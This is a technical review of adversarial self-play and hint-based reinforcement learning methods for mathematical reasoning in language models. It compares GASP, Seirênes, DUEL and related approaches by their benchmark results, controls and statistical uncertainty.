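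DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered from 95.6% of planted errors after training on its own corrections, compared with 52.7% after training on GPT-5's. Training on GPT-5's corrections also changed the model's internal representations more and reduced its accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Self-written corrections may have worked better in this setup because they were more probable under the model, but the two sets may also differ in style or in how closely they fit the rest of the solution.

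### The maze experiment

Li and colleagues illustrate the shortage of successes with a small maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal in time and 0 otherwise. GRPO first trains the agent from a normal starting point until it reliably follows one route. Training then continues from a misleading corridor, where the agent has to backtrack through a narrow junction to rejoin that route.

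With GRPO alone, the agent explored the corridor for a long time before it found the junction. Even after rejoining the route, it often left it again because it had partly forgotten the way. The guided version saved the parts of the agent's own attempts that led back to the known route and trained the agent to imitate them. Over five runs of each version, the guided agent succeeded much earlier and could still reach the goal from its original starting point.

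The maze result shows that rewarding a partial success can speed up recovery and protect an existing skill. The maze is an imperfect stand-in for GASP, because its agent has to find its way back by chance before it has anything to imitate, while GASP's model sees the correct passage and can write a correction from the first step. The maze also has no teacher, so it doesn't test whether self-written corrections are better.

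### Results for four models

For each test, the table gives a percentage before training, after adversarial self-play without guidance, and after the full method. All four tests use GSM8K problems. *Recoverability* is accuracy after GPT-5 has planted an error in a correct solution. *Error diagnosis* requires the model to find the first wrong step in a given solution and explain it. *Self-revision* is the share of its failed problems that the model solves after seeing its own wrong solution labeled as incorrect.

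| Model | Clean accuracy | Recoverability | Error diagnosis | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7 / 60.2 / 70.3 | 12.4 / 34.4 / 95.6 | 12.1 / 15.8 / 87.4 | 0.2 / 2.1 / 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9 / 69.2 / 72.4 | 14.3 / 36.7 / 98.6 | 13.8 / 18.3 / 90.2 | 0.2 / 1.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 / 79.2 / 82.9 | 13.8 / 40.5 / 98.2 | 15.4 / 22.7 / 92.8 | 2.3 / 4.6 / 9.3 |
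| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 / 87.3 / 93.7 | 14.7 / 44.4 / 98.7 | 18.2 / 26.9 / 95.1 | 4.2 / 6.4 / 10.7 |

Most of the improvement depends on the guidance. Self-play alone raised clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points, while the full method raised it by 4.5 to 11.6. The contest between the roles, without guidance, therefore produced only about an eighth to a third of the total gain on clean problems. (In both versions the adversary keeps learning. Li and colleagues also tried a fixed adversary and GPT-5 in that role.)

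The recoverability and diagnosis scores in this table cover only problems that passed a screening like the one used for training, with four correct answers out of four. This separates resistance to errors from basic ability, but it leaves out the harder problems. On the full benchmarks, the trained models score much lower:

| Model after full GASP training | Recoverability, screened | Recoverability, full | Diagnosis, screened | Diagnosis, full |
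|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.6 | 78.5 | 87.4 | 43.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 98.6 | 79.7 | 90.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.2 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 72.7 |

These are still large improvements, since full-benchmark recoverability was between 7.2% and 10.2% before training. But a model that diagnoses 87.4% of errors on problems it has mastered and 43.7% overall isn't yet a reliable checker of other people's solutions.

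Two results are puzzling. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models score higher on the full benchmark with a planted error than on clean problems (78.5% against 70.3%, and 79.7% against 72.4%). The correct opening before the error may help more than the error hurts, though Li and colleagues don't say where that opening comes from when the model can't solve the problem. In a separate test with reworded questions, the untrained DeepScaleR model scored 25.6% on the screened GSM8K problems and 39.2% on the full set, even though the screened problems should be easier. Some of the starting scores may therefore be too low.

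Self-revision is the most relevant test of whether the habit of checking carries over to the model's own mistakes, and the gains are small. The smallest Qwen-based model recovers from 95.6% of planted errors on problems it has mastered but fixes only 6.1% of its own failures. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a planted error interrupts a correct solution, while the model's own failures often come from problems it can't solve. But the difference shows that repairing planted errors is much easier.

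The "Wait" result suggests another explanation for the large effect of guidance. The model learns to imitate a correction that comes immediately after the corrupted passage, so training may mainly teach it to stop there and correct itself, using an ability it already had. One could test this by appending "Wait" to the corrupted passage and measuring how often the untrained model recovers. If it recovers almost as often as the trained model, GASP has taught the model a useful habit of correcting itself but little new mathematics.

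### The token limit and the missing control

GASP limits each training response to 1,024 tokens, which is short for models that normally write long chains of reasoning. The starting scores suggest that the limit affects performance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started at 58.7% on grade-school problems in the GASP tests, but it scored 83.5% on MATH500, a set of much harder competition problems, in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026).

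If the GASP tests used the same token limit as training, many of the initial model's wrong answers may have been unfinished. Training could then raise both accuracy and recoverability by teaching the model to finish sooner, even if its reasoning did not improve. Li and Goyal allowed up to 32,000 tokens in their recoverability test, where the same model recovered 60.6% of the time and Qwen3-8B 85.9%, both without adversarial training. Their test used different problems and inserted an unrelated passage rather than a small error, so the token limit is only one possible reason for the difference.

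Li and colleagues didn't include a run of clean RL with the same limit, which would show how much of the gain comes from shorter answers or from reinforcement learning in general. They compare GASP with the initial models and with other versions of GASP. The missing run is a serious gap because ordinary GRPO on clean problems can improve recoverability by itself, as Li and Goyal found. The evidence for guidance is stronger, since the versions with and without it had matched training budgets.

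### Wrong openings compared with clean RL

Two related methods do include a clean-RL control. Both make the reasoner continue from the opening of a real wrong solution, and neither trains an adversary.

Kim and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the MATH training problems. They sampled 128 solutions to each problem and selected the 2,147 problems that the model got right between 121 and 127 times. For each, they took one wrong solution and kept its opening, up to a point from which the model would recover about half the time. Training from these openings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Clean RL reached 40.7% when trained on the same problems and 40.9% when trained on the full MATH training set.

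This supports the idea that misleading text helps by restoring the training signal on easy problems. Clean RL on an equal number of new problems, which the model solved about half the time, reached 44.0%, so wrong openings were about as useful as new problems of the right difficulty.

Training on wrong openings also made the model better at recovering from its own errors, which training on fresh problems did not. Kim and colleagues tested recovery on 131 problems from MATH500, giving each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the initial model, 16.9 points for the model trained on fresh problems, and 6.5 points for the one trained on wrong openings.

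Training on wrong openings also made the model benefit less from correct reasoning. When the first 30% came from a correct solution, the initial model's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 70.3%, while the trained model's rose only from 53.4% to 65.5%. GASP could have the same side effect. During its training, the passage just before the reasoner takes over always contains an error, so a model could learn to discount whatever it has just written. Testing GASP-trained models with the original, correct passage left in place would show whether this happens.

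*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took wrong openings from a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. It adjusted the opening's length for each problem to keep the reasoner's success rate near 75%. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and one set of general reasoning puzzles.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| GRPO on clean problems | 39.6 | 43.0 |
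| GRPO with correct openings | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| GRPO with wrong openings | 42.2 | 44.9 |

Part of the gain doesn't seem to depend on detecting mistakes. When Xu and colleagues replaced the wrong openings with random tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.5, about a third of the way from clean GRPO's score to the full method's. It scored 40.7 with openings taken from its own earlier mistakes. Those mistakes did more damage at first than the weaker model's mistakes did, but the reasoner soon learned to recover from them.

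Recovery also took more tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 1,843 tokens during this training, compared with 974 under clean GRPO, and each training step took 37% longer. Responses that long would exceed GASP's limit.

Both methods avoid the shortage of successes by controlling how much of the wrong solution they reveal, so they don't need repair guidance. GASP doesn't control difficulty this way. Its adversary gets the highest reward when every continuation fails, so GASP needs the guidance to make up for the shortage of successes.

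### Criticism after the answer

Misleading text can also come after the model has finished its solution. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the Critic-Discernment Game, in which a prover solves a problem and then receives a criticism of its solution. A helpful critic tries to point out the real mistake if the answer was wrong, and a misleading critic invents one if it was right. The prover isn't told which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to change its answer.

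In one published example, the prover wrote that no letter in THAT repeats and counted 24 ways to arrange the letters. The helpful critic pointed out the two Ts, and the prover corrected its answer to 12.

| | Seirênes | GASP | Critic-Discernment Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the misleading text goes | Beside the problem | Inside an unfinished solution | After a finished solution |
| What the adversary sees | The problem | The problem, a correct opening and the next correct passage | The problem and a correct solution |
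| Warning to the solver | It may not help | None | It may be misleading or irrelevant |
| Helpful text mixed in | No | No | Yes |
| Weights | Shared | Shared | Separate |

A model can earn full marks in Seirênes by ignoring every hint, and GASP never penalises distrust of the latest passage. The Critic-Discernment Game includes a helpful critic, so a prover that ignores all criticism never fixes its wrong answers. The prover would also give up right answers if it accepted all criticism, so it does best by working out whether its solution is correct.

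Both critics receive the same prompt, which presents the solution as wrong and asks for the first mistake. This keeps their styles similar, so the prover can't easily recognise the misleading critic by how it writes. The misleading critic learns to deceive without being told to, because training keeps only its criticisms that fool the prover in at least three of four attempts.

Wang and colleagues start the prover and the two critics from the same model, then train each separately with ReST, which fine-tunes a model only on its own successful responses. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500. The first round had almost no effect on either score. Wang and colleagues attribute the second-round gain to the misleading critic, which had become harder to resist after training.

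The main control is Expert Iteration, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions without any critics. With the same training budget, it reached 87.2% on GSM8K and 50.8% on MATH500, so the game had no clear advantage on ordinary problems. The game did better on tests of checking solutions. One test asks the model to judge whether a given step in a MATH500 solution is correct, and is scored by F₁, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The score was 64.4 before training, 67.4 after Expert Iteration and 71.4 after the game.

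Training with only one kind of critic worked less well than training with both. The difference was clearest when the model reviewed its own MATH500 answers without a critic. This review raised accuracy by 1.0 point before any of this training and by 1.4 points after training with both critics. It lowered accuracy by 3.0 points after training with only the misleading critic and by 0.5 points after training with only the helpful one. The pattern was weaker on GSM8K, where reviewing lowered accuracy slightly less for both single-critic versions than for the original model.

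## Does this training beat ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Seirênes beat clean RL by an average of 3.8 to 5.5 points, depending on the model. These experiments are the main evidence on the question, since GASP has no clean-RL run for comparison. No independent replication of Seirênes appears to have come out by December 2026.

The comparison covers three models and seven mathematics benchmarks: the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, the 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), IMO-Bench, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The test prompts contain no hints, so the scores measure ordinary problem solving. Each model answers every AIME and HMMT problem 32 times and every other problem four times, and its score is the average share of correct answers.

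### Gains over the untrained model and over clean RL

Zhang and colleagues emphasise gains of 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points over the model before training. The gains over clean RL are about half as large.

| Model | Before training | Best clean RL, same budget | Seirênes | Gain over untrained model | Lead over clean RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 53.7 (Dr. GRPO) | 58.0 | +10.2 | +4.3 |
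| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 (DAPO) | 22.9 | +9.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 (DAPO) | 63.9 | +7.2 | +3.8 |

Zhang and colleagues' code repository makes the two figures easy to confuse because it lists a "strong RL baseline" beside a gain measured against the untrained model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that baseline is LUFFY, which differs from ordinary RL because it learns partly from a stronger model's solutions.

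A gain over the untrained model can include ability that the model already had but seldom used. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that starting the responses of untrained Olmo-3 and Qwen3 models with short cues was alone enough to recover much of the accuracy that reinforcement learning would have added on MATH-500. The effect may be smaller for Seirênes, which starts from instruction-tuned models. Comparing with clean RL avoids most of this problem, because clean RL can also bring out that ability.

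Seirênes scored higher than clean RL on all seven benchmarks with all three models. Its smallest lead was 1.1 points, for the 30-billion-parameter model on Minerva Math, and its largest was 9.3 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024.

Seirênes's lead also depends on which clean algorithm it is compared with. Dr. GRPO beat DAPO by 1.6 points on the 4-billion-parameter model, but Zhang and colleagues ran only DAPO on the other two models. If Dr. GRPO had the same advantage on those models, Seirênes would lead by 3.9 points instead of 5.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 2.2 instead of 3.8 on the largest.

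### Does extra computation explain the lead?

Zhang and colleagues trained the clean baselines with "the same training budget", but do not say whether this means steps, rollouts or hours. This matters because Seirênes generates three times as many solutions per problem.

A separate test fixes the time instead. It gives three training methods 40 hours each on identical hardware and tracks their accuracy on AIME 2025:

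- DAPO with 8 clean rollouts per problem
- DAPO with 24 clean rollouts per problem
- Seirênes with 8 clean rollouts, two hints and 16 hinted rollouts

Seirênes improved faster than DAPO with either 8 or 24 rollouts per problem and finished with the highest accuracy, which was still rising. DAPO with 8 rollouts gets through more problems in the same time, so its lower score suggests that Seirênes provides a benefit that more clean training would not. DAPO with 24 rollouts generates as many solutions per problem as Seirênes, so its lower score suggests that the hints matter as well as the number of solutions.

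Larger groups are also less likely to have the same mark on every rollout. On a problem the model solves 95% of the time, moving from 8 rollouts to 24 lowers the share of all-correct groups from 66% to 29%. At a 99% success rate, 79% of groups of 24 are still all correct, so hints could help in more cases.

The 40-hour test is narrower than the main comparison because it uses one 30-problem benchmark and leaves out Dr. GRPO. In the main comparison, Dr. GRPO was the stronger clean method on AIME 2025 for the 4-billion-parameter model, scoring 63.3% against DAPO's 60.2%. Seirênes scored 64.9%.

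Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of hints per problem. One hint gave a large improvement over a clean run with a matched budget. Two hints raised the average to 58.0%, and four raised it further, so the benefit doesn't depend on using exactly two. But the model writes 16 solutions per problem with one hint, 24 with two and 40 with four, so the improvements beyond one hint could come from the extra solutions. The team didn't have the budget to train with four hints until the scores stopped rising.

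### Would harder problems work as well?

The choice of training problems may favour Seirênes. Zhang and colleagues had each model attempt problems from two large collections, DAPO-Math-17K and OpenR1-Math, eight times each to estimate how difficult they were for that model. They then sampled evenly across difficulty levels, which gave 6,853 problems for the 4-billion-parameter model.

With clean RL, the model learns little from the easier problems in this set, and more problems become easy as training proceeds. One could replace the problems it has mastered with harder ones from the same collections instead of adding hints. DAPO-Math-17K alone has about 17,000 problems, so plenty remained unused.

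Choosing better problems might work as well as adding misleading hints. Kim and colleagues found new problems of suitable difficulty almost as useful as wrong openings, but Seirênes reports no comparable run. Its results show that misleading hints help a model learn more from a fixed set of problems, which is valuable when solved problems are scarce.

*Agon* (2026) reports a similar uncertainty about competition between two models. One model solves a problem alone, and the other then solves it after reading a summary of the first model's answer. The competitive version adds a bonus for correct answers in harder contexts. According to the paper, this bonus might help simply by giving those answers more weight rather than by making the models compete, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

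The same could be true of Seirênes, because GRPO also gives extra weight to rare correct answers. The wrong-opening methods of Kim and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues beat clean RL by roughly 2 to 4 points without training an adversary. The comparison is rough because they used different models and benchmarks, but it suggests that much of Seirênes's lead could come from difficulty alone.

### How certain is the lead?

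Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, but a similar experiment gives some idea of how much their results might vary. *Teach to Learn* (Zile Wang, Zijian Li and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with several methods, using three random seeds for each combination. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.8 points, presumably for the average over its nine benchmarks. If Seirênes and clean RL each have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. All three leads are more than three times that, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain them.

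The small size of the contests is a bigger concern. Each AIME has 30 problems and HMMT has about as many, so one problem is worth roughly 3.3 points. Answering each problem 32 times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers on its score, but a contest can still happen to contain several problems that suit one model. If the difference in success rate between two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the average difference over 30 problems has a standard error of 3.7 points.

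These four small contests make up four-sevenths of the overall average. The other three benchmarks contain hundreds of problems each and give a steadier estimate.

| Seirênes' lead over the best clean RL run | All seven | Four small contests | Three larger sets | AIME and HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.5 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
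| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

The lead on the larger sets is still substantial for the two smaller models. For the 30-billion-parameter model it is only 1.7 points, so most of that model's overall lead comes from about 120 contest problems.

The last column is a check for memorisation. AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026 took place in February 2026, after all three starting models were released, so those models can't have seen the problems in their original training. The lead on these contests is about the same as on the full set, or larger.

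The AIME 2024 results are less reliable because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark may overlap with their training problems, one source of which includes older contests. Without AIME 2024, the lead is 3.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 5.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for the largest. Memorisation may therefore have raised the 4-billion-parameter model's result somewhat, but it doesn't account for the overall lead.

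All three models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and results on Qwen don't always carry over to other models of the same size. The method in *Teach to Learn* beat GRPO by 3.6 points on Qwen3-1.7B but by 1.7 points on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The Llama model started at only 4.5%, though, so the smaller gain may be due more to its weakness than to its family.

It would be useful to replicate Seirênes on another model family, but it would take some work. When Zhang and colleagues published their repository in May 2026, it contained code for running the benchmarks but not for training.

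### Are misleading hints better than helpful ones?

Zhang and colleagues also compare Seirênes with four methods that add helpful text. SAGE and Scaf-GRPO give the model hints based on a reference solution. InT uses a reference solution to find the mistake in a failed attempt and suggest a correction. LUFFY mixes solutions from a stronger model into the training data.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Same training budget as Seirênes |
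|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 18.7 | – | No |
| SAGE | 18.6 | 48.2 | No |
| Scaf-GRPO | – | 48.1 | No |
| InT | – | 53.3 | No |
| Best clean RL | 17.4 | 53.7 | Yes |
| Seirênes | 22.9 | 58.0 | Yes |

Seirênes has the highest score in both columns, but this doesn't show that misleading hints are better than helpful ones. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the clean baselines. For the helpful-hint methods, they used the original developers' released models where available, and those differed in training data and amount of training. SAGE added 4.8 points to the 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.4 to the 4-billion-parameter model, where clean RL added 5.9. The 0.4-point gain may be due more to how the released model was trained than to the value of helpful hints.

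*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) compares training methods more fairly. It trains a small model on visual mathematics problems in eleven ways, including plain GRPO and three kinds of hint, with the same problems, number of steps, batch size and random seed. A similar experiment that included misleading hints would answer the question much more directly.

Other experiments rank the helpful-hint methods differently. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that LUFFY averaged 18.6% on Qwen2.5-3B, below plain GRPO's 19.7%. The paper's own method, RGPO, reached 26.8%. It shows the model more of a reference solution after each failure and less after each success, then trains it to produce the successful solutions without the hint.

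*Teach to Learn* is the closest counterpart to Seirênes in which the model writes helpful context instead of misleading context. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, it reads a reference solution, writes four hints and tries the problem eight more times with each one. Training rewards hints that raise its success rate. Qwen3-8B averaged 38.0% on nine benchmarks before training, 47.6% after GRPO and 53.8% after *Teach to Learn*.

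That lead of 6.2 points over GRPO is larger than any in the Seirênes comparison. But the method generates up to 32 extra solutions for every failed problem, and the paper compares the method's computing time only with that of another hint method, not with GRPO's. Some of the lead could therefore come from extra computation. The method also needs reference solutions, whereas Seirênes needs only final answers.

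A model trained with helpful hints can learn to rely on them and then do worse without them, a risk that misleading hints may avoid. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a general problem for hint-based training. In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, a model trained with the full solution in its prompt fell to the 1% chance level when the solution was removed. In *Teach to Learn*, giving the hinted solutions a fixed weight throughout training led to a score of 45.0%, below plain GRPO. Reducing their weight as the model solved more problems alone produced the 53.8% result.

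Seirênes also trains mostly on prompts that differ from those in the tests, since two-thirds of its solutions come from prompts with a hint. But the model has little reason to rely on a misleading hint, so removing the hint should hurt performance less. A useful experiment would test whether Seirênes also improves when the weight on hinted solutions falls during training.

### How do the scores compare with the strongest models?

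The Seirênes scores are well below the frontier. In tests without hints, Zhang and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Flash at 93.3% on AIME 2026 and 67.2% on IMO-Bench. Their best trained model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 79.7% and 46.7%. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and Phan and colleagues name Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 among the current frontier models. No published test shows whether Seirênes would improve a model that already solves nearly every AIME problem. Measuring any gain in such a model would require harder problems.

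Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. On Minerva Math, Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.8% in the Seirênes tests, while the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, a far weaker model, scored 52.6% in *Teach to Learn*. The two papers probably prompt the models or grade the answers differently. Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem if every method is prompted and graded the same way.

### DUEL: adversarial training with images

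*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial self-play to models that process both images and text. A challenger looks at an image and writes a true statement about it, then changes a few words to make the statement false. A solver sees the image with each statement and judges whether the statement is true. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, plus a bonus for keeping the two statements similar.

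Unlike Seirênes, DUEL uses separate weights for its challenger and solver, though both start from the same model, and it has no independently known answers. Training assumes that the statement meant to be true is true and that the altered one is false. If the challenger misreads a chart, the solver can lose reward for reading it correctly.

The solver's reward also depends on how confidently it writes. If σ is +1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a wrong one, the reward for a response of T tokens is

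$$R=\sigma\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(w_t)\right)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(w<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the solver gave to token t. Two correct responses usually get different rewards, so a group in which every judgement is correct still produces an update. But the update then depends only on confidence. A correct response earns about 0.11 if its tokens typically had a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if they had 50%. A wrong response loses the same amounts. Qiu and colleagues say that the reward penalises confident errors, but the published formula penalises them less than hesitant ones.

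The improvements are small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on eight visual reasoning benchmarks rose from 64.6% to 66.0%. Three other models gained 1.1 to 1.8 points, including Gemma3-12B, which is outside the Qwen family. Qiu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points on individual benchmarks, but they calculated these by sampling answers five times, so the deviations don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

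DUEL has no matched run without the adversarial contest. The nearest comparison is MM-UPT, which uses GRPO on unlabelled data without a challenger and reached 65.1%, 0.9 points less than DUEL. DUEL probably used about one and a half times as much computation as MM-UPT. It took about 48 hours of processor time, compared with 64 for MM-UPT, but on chips that Qiu and colleagues describe as roughly twice as fast.

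In one variant, the challenger wrote the false statement independently instead of altering the true one. The average over the eight benchmarks fell to 64.6%, the same as before training, so the whole gain depends on pairing similar statements. Because the challenger still learned in this variant, the result doesn't show whether training it also contributes. A comparison with a challenger whose weights stay fixed, but which writes the same kind of pairs, would show this.

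Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the gain to self-play because 1,000 images worked nearly as well as 12,000. That result shows only that the method needs few images. A fixed challenger that writes good pairs could explain it equally well.

DUEL also became unstable in longer training. After about 3,000 steps, the solver increasingly rejected every statement, and its reward for accepting true ones fell toward zero. Setting a minimum reward for correct judgements kept the rewards stable through 5,000 steps. The main results come from 5,000-step runs without this fix, so the solver may have been getting worse at recognising true statements by the end of training.

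## Does the adversary have to keep learning?

Seirênes trains its adversary throughout, but its lead over clean RL doesn't show that the continued training is necessary. Adding hints changes three things at once: the model sees each problem in more than one form, the problems become harder, and the hints change as the model improves. Three comparisons would separate these effects.

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
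|---|---|
| More varied prompts | Clean RL against training with harmless hints that change every round |
| Harder prompts | Those harmless hints against misleading ones, written afresh every round by a frozen copy of the original model |
| An opponent that adapts | The frozen copy against an adversary that keeps training |

No published experiment runs the whole sequence, but several cover parts of it.

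### Varied prompts without an opponent

Varying the prompt can help even when nothing in it is misleading. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics problems, randomly choosing the template around each problem from a pool of 13 (35 for the DeepSeek model). Some templates contain instructions to reason inside special tags, some simply to work step by step, and some to check the solution. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks, where every problem used the same default template.

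| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Varied templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

Lu and colleagues explain the gain by splitting the gradient for template k into two parts:

$$G_k=G_{\text{shared}}+\xi_k$$

The shared part improves reasoning under any template, while ξ<sub>k</sub> only fits the model to the wording and format of template k. Averaging over many templates keeps the shared part and largely cancels the rest. Hints could work the same way, since each surrounds the problem with different text.

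These runs tested more than variety. Some templates make the model practise checking its work, and the model is also rewarded for following each template's format. Lu and colleagues found that without this format reward, the model ignored the templates and training still collapsed early. Seirênes doesn't reward the model for using or discussing a hint, so variety alone may help it less.

### Static hints in Seirênes

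Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct: clean RL, static hints that the model wrote before training, static hints from Gemini 3 Flash, and the live adversary. Both kinds of static hint helped, but both runs levelled off below the live adversary, which averaged 58.0%. Static hints therefore account for part of the live adversary's lead over clean RL, and only the rest can come from keeping the adversary live.

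To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues recorded the average gap between clean and hinted success in each batch. The table covers the 206 training steps that the three runs with hints shared.

| | Static, own | Static, Gemini | Live adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a gap above 3 points | 36.4% | 30.1% | 55.8% |
| Above 4 points | 18.0% | 11.2% | 34.5% |
| Above 5 points | 6.3% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
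| Above 5 points, first half of training | 8.7% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| Above 5 points, second half | 3.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Longest run of steps above 5 points | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The live adversary clearly had more effect than the static hints, and the effect lasted. The best evidence is the run of 11 consecutive steps above 5 points, which would almost never happen if each step independently had a 19.4% chance of passing that mark. With static hints, the few steps above 5 points were isolated, as one would expect from noise.

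The evidence that static hints fade is weaker. The percentages correspond to 9 steps in the first half and 4 in the second for the model's own hints, and to 4 and then 1 for Gemini's. Together, that is 13 steps and then 5. If nothing had changed between the halves, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues also say that the live adversary's pressure grew, but it rose only from 19 steps to 21.

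Gemini's hints had less effect than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's own hints, so the Gemini run doesn't test whether very damaging static hints would be enough. Being better at mathematics evidently doesn't by itself make a model write more damaging hints.

### How much pressure did the hints apply?

The 5-point threshold makes the difference between the runs look larger than it is. If the batch gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the percentages in the table imply a typical gap of about 3.3 points with the live adversary, 2.4 with the model's own static hints and 2.3 with Gemini's. Training the adversary therefore widened the typical gap by about one point.

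Zhang and colleagues note that the live adversary's advantage grows as the threshold rises. They conclude that the advantage lies in the strongest attacks rather than the typical ones, but a uniform increase in the gaps would produce much the same pattern. In the run with the model's own static hints, 6.3% of steps have a gap above 5 points and 18.0% have a gap above 4. If every gap in that run rose by one point, 18.0% of steps would be above 5 points, close to the live adversary's 19.4%.

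A gap of 3.3 points is about half an extra failure among the 16 hinted solutions to a problem. A gap this small can still matter for problems that the model has nearly mastered. If the model solves a problem 98% of the time without a hint, only 15% of groups of eight solutions contain both right and wrong answers. That share rises to 35% if the success rate drops by 3.3 points, and to 30% if it drops by 2.4 points.

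By this calculation, static hints would restore most of the training signal that the live adversary restores, so extra difficulty alone seems too small to explain its higher final score. Larger differences could cancel out in the average, because a hint may defeat the model on one problem while other hints help it on others. A histogram of the gaps for individual problems would show whether the live adversary produces more hints of useful strength.

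Some of this pressure may also come from the mere presence of a hint. If the presence of any hint lowered the model's score by two points, the static hints would hardly be misleading it.

### Fresh hints or a trained adversary?

Unlike a static set of hints, the live adversary provides new hints every round and is rewarded in training for misleading the reasoner. Each problem came up around seven times in the main run, so a model trained on static hints could learn to dismiss those particular hints without getting better at judging new ones. New hints would prevent this even if the adversary were not rewarded.

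An experiment with helpful hints separates these two factors. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, tested versions of SAGE, in which the model writes its own hints from a reference solution. Training doesn't reward the hints, so the hint writer changes only because the model does. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on 4,500 problems for which clean RL had never produced a correct solution.

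| Hints used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original model's, one per problem, fixed | 55.4 |
| The original model's, ten per problem, fixed | 56.3 |
| GPT-5's, fixed | 56.5 |
| The current model's, rewritten at every step | 58.3 |

Using ten fixed hints instead of one added 0.9 points, and using hints from the current model added another 2.0. If misleading hints behave similarly, a live adversary could have much of its advantage over static hints even without being trained with its own reward.

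The benefit of rewriting hints depended on how long training lasted and how much help the hints gave. After 200 steps, training with rewritten hints scored 56.4, level with GPT-5's fixed hints. Over the next 200 steps, the score rose by 1.9 points with rewritten hints but did not improve with GPT-5's. With the most detailed hints, rewriting gained only 0.1 points over fixed hints in 200 steps.

Liao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for updating hints. A group is most likely to be mixed when the model succeeds half the time, but the success rate with a given hint changes as the model learns. A helpful hint eventually makes the problem too easy, and a misleading one stops causing failures.

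The same reasoning counts against the idea that variety helps because hints of varied difficulty produce more mixed groups. The chance of a mixed group is a concave function of the success rate (its graph curves downward), so hints that vary in difficulty produce fewer mixed groups than hints of uniform difficulty with the same average success rate. For groups of eight, two hints that both give 50% success produce mixed groups 99% of the time. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but only 34% of groups are mixed. Any benefit from varied wording must therefore outweigh this loss of mixed groups or come from hints of similar difficulty.

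Updating hints isn't always better, however. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) trains a recommendation system with hints that reveal the start of the correct output. It favours setting each hint's length once, before reinforcement learning, over recomputing it during training. Fixed hints give the model a stable target and require fewer rollouts. But a misleading hint isn't part of the answer, so keeping it fixed has less obvious value.

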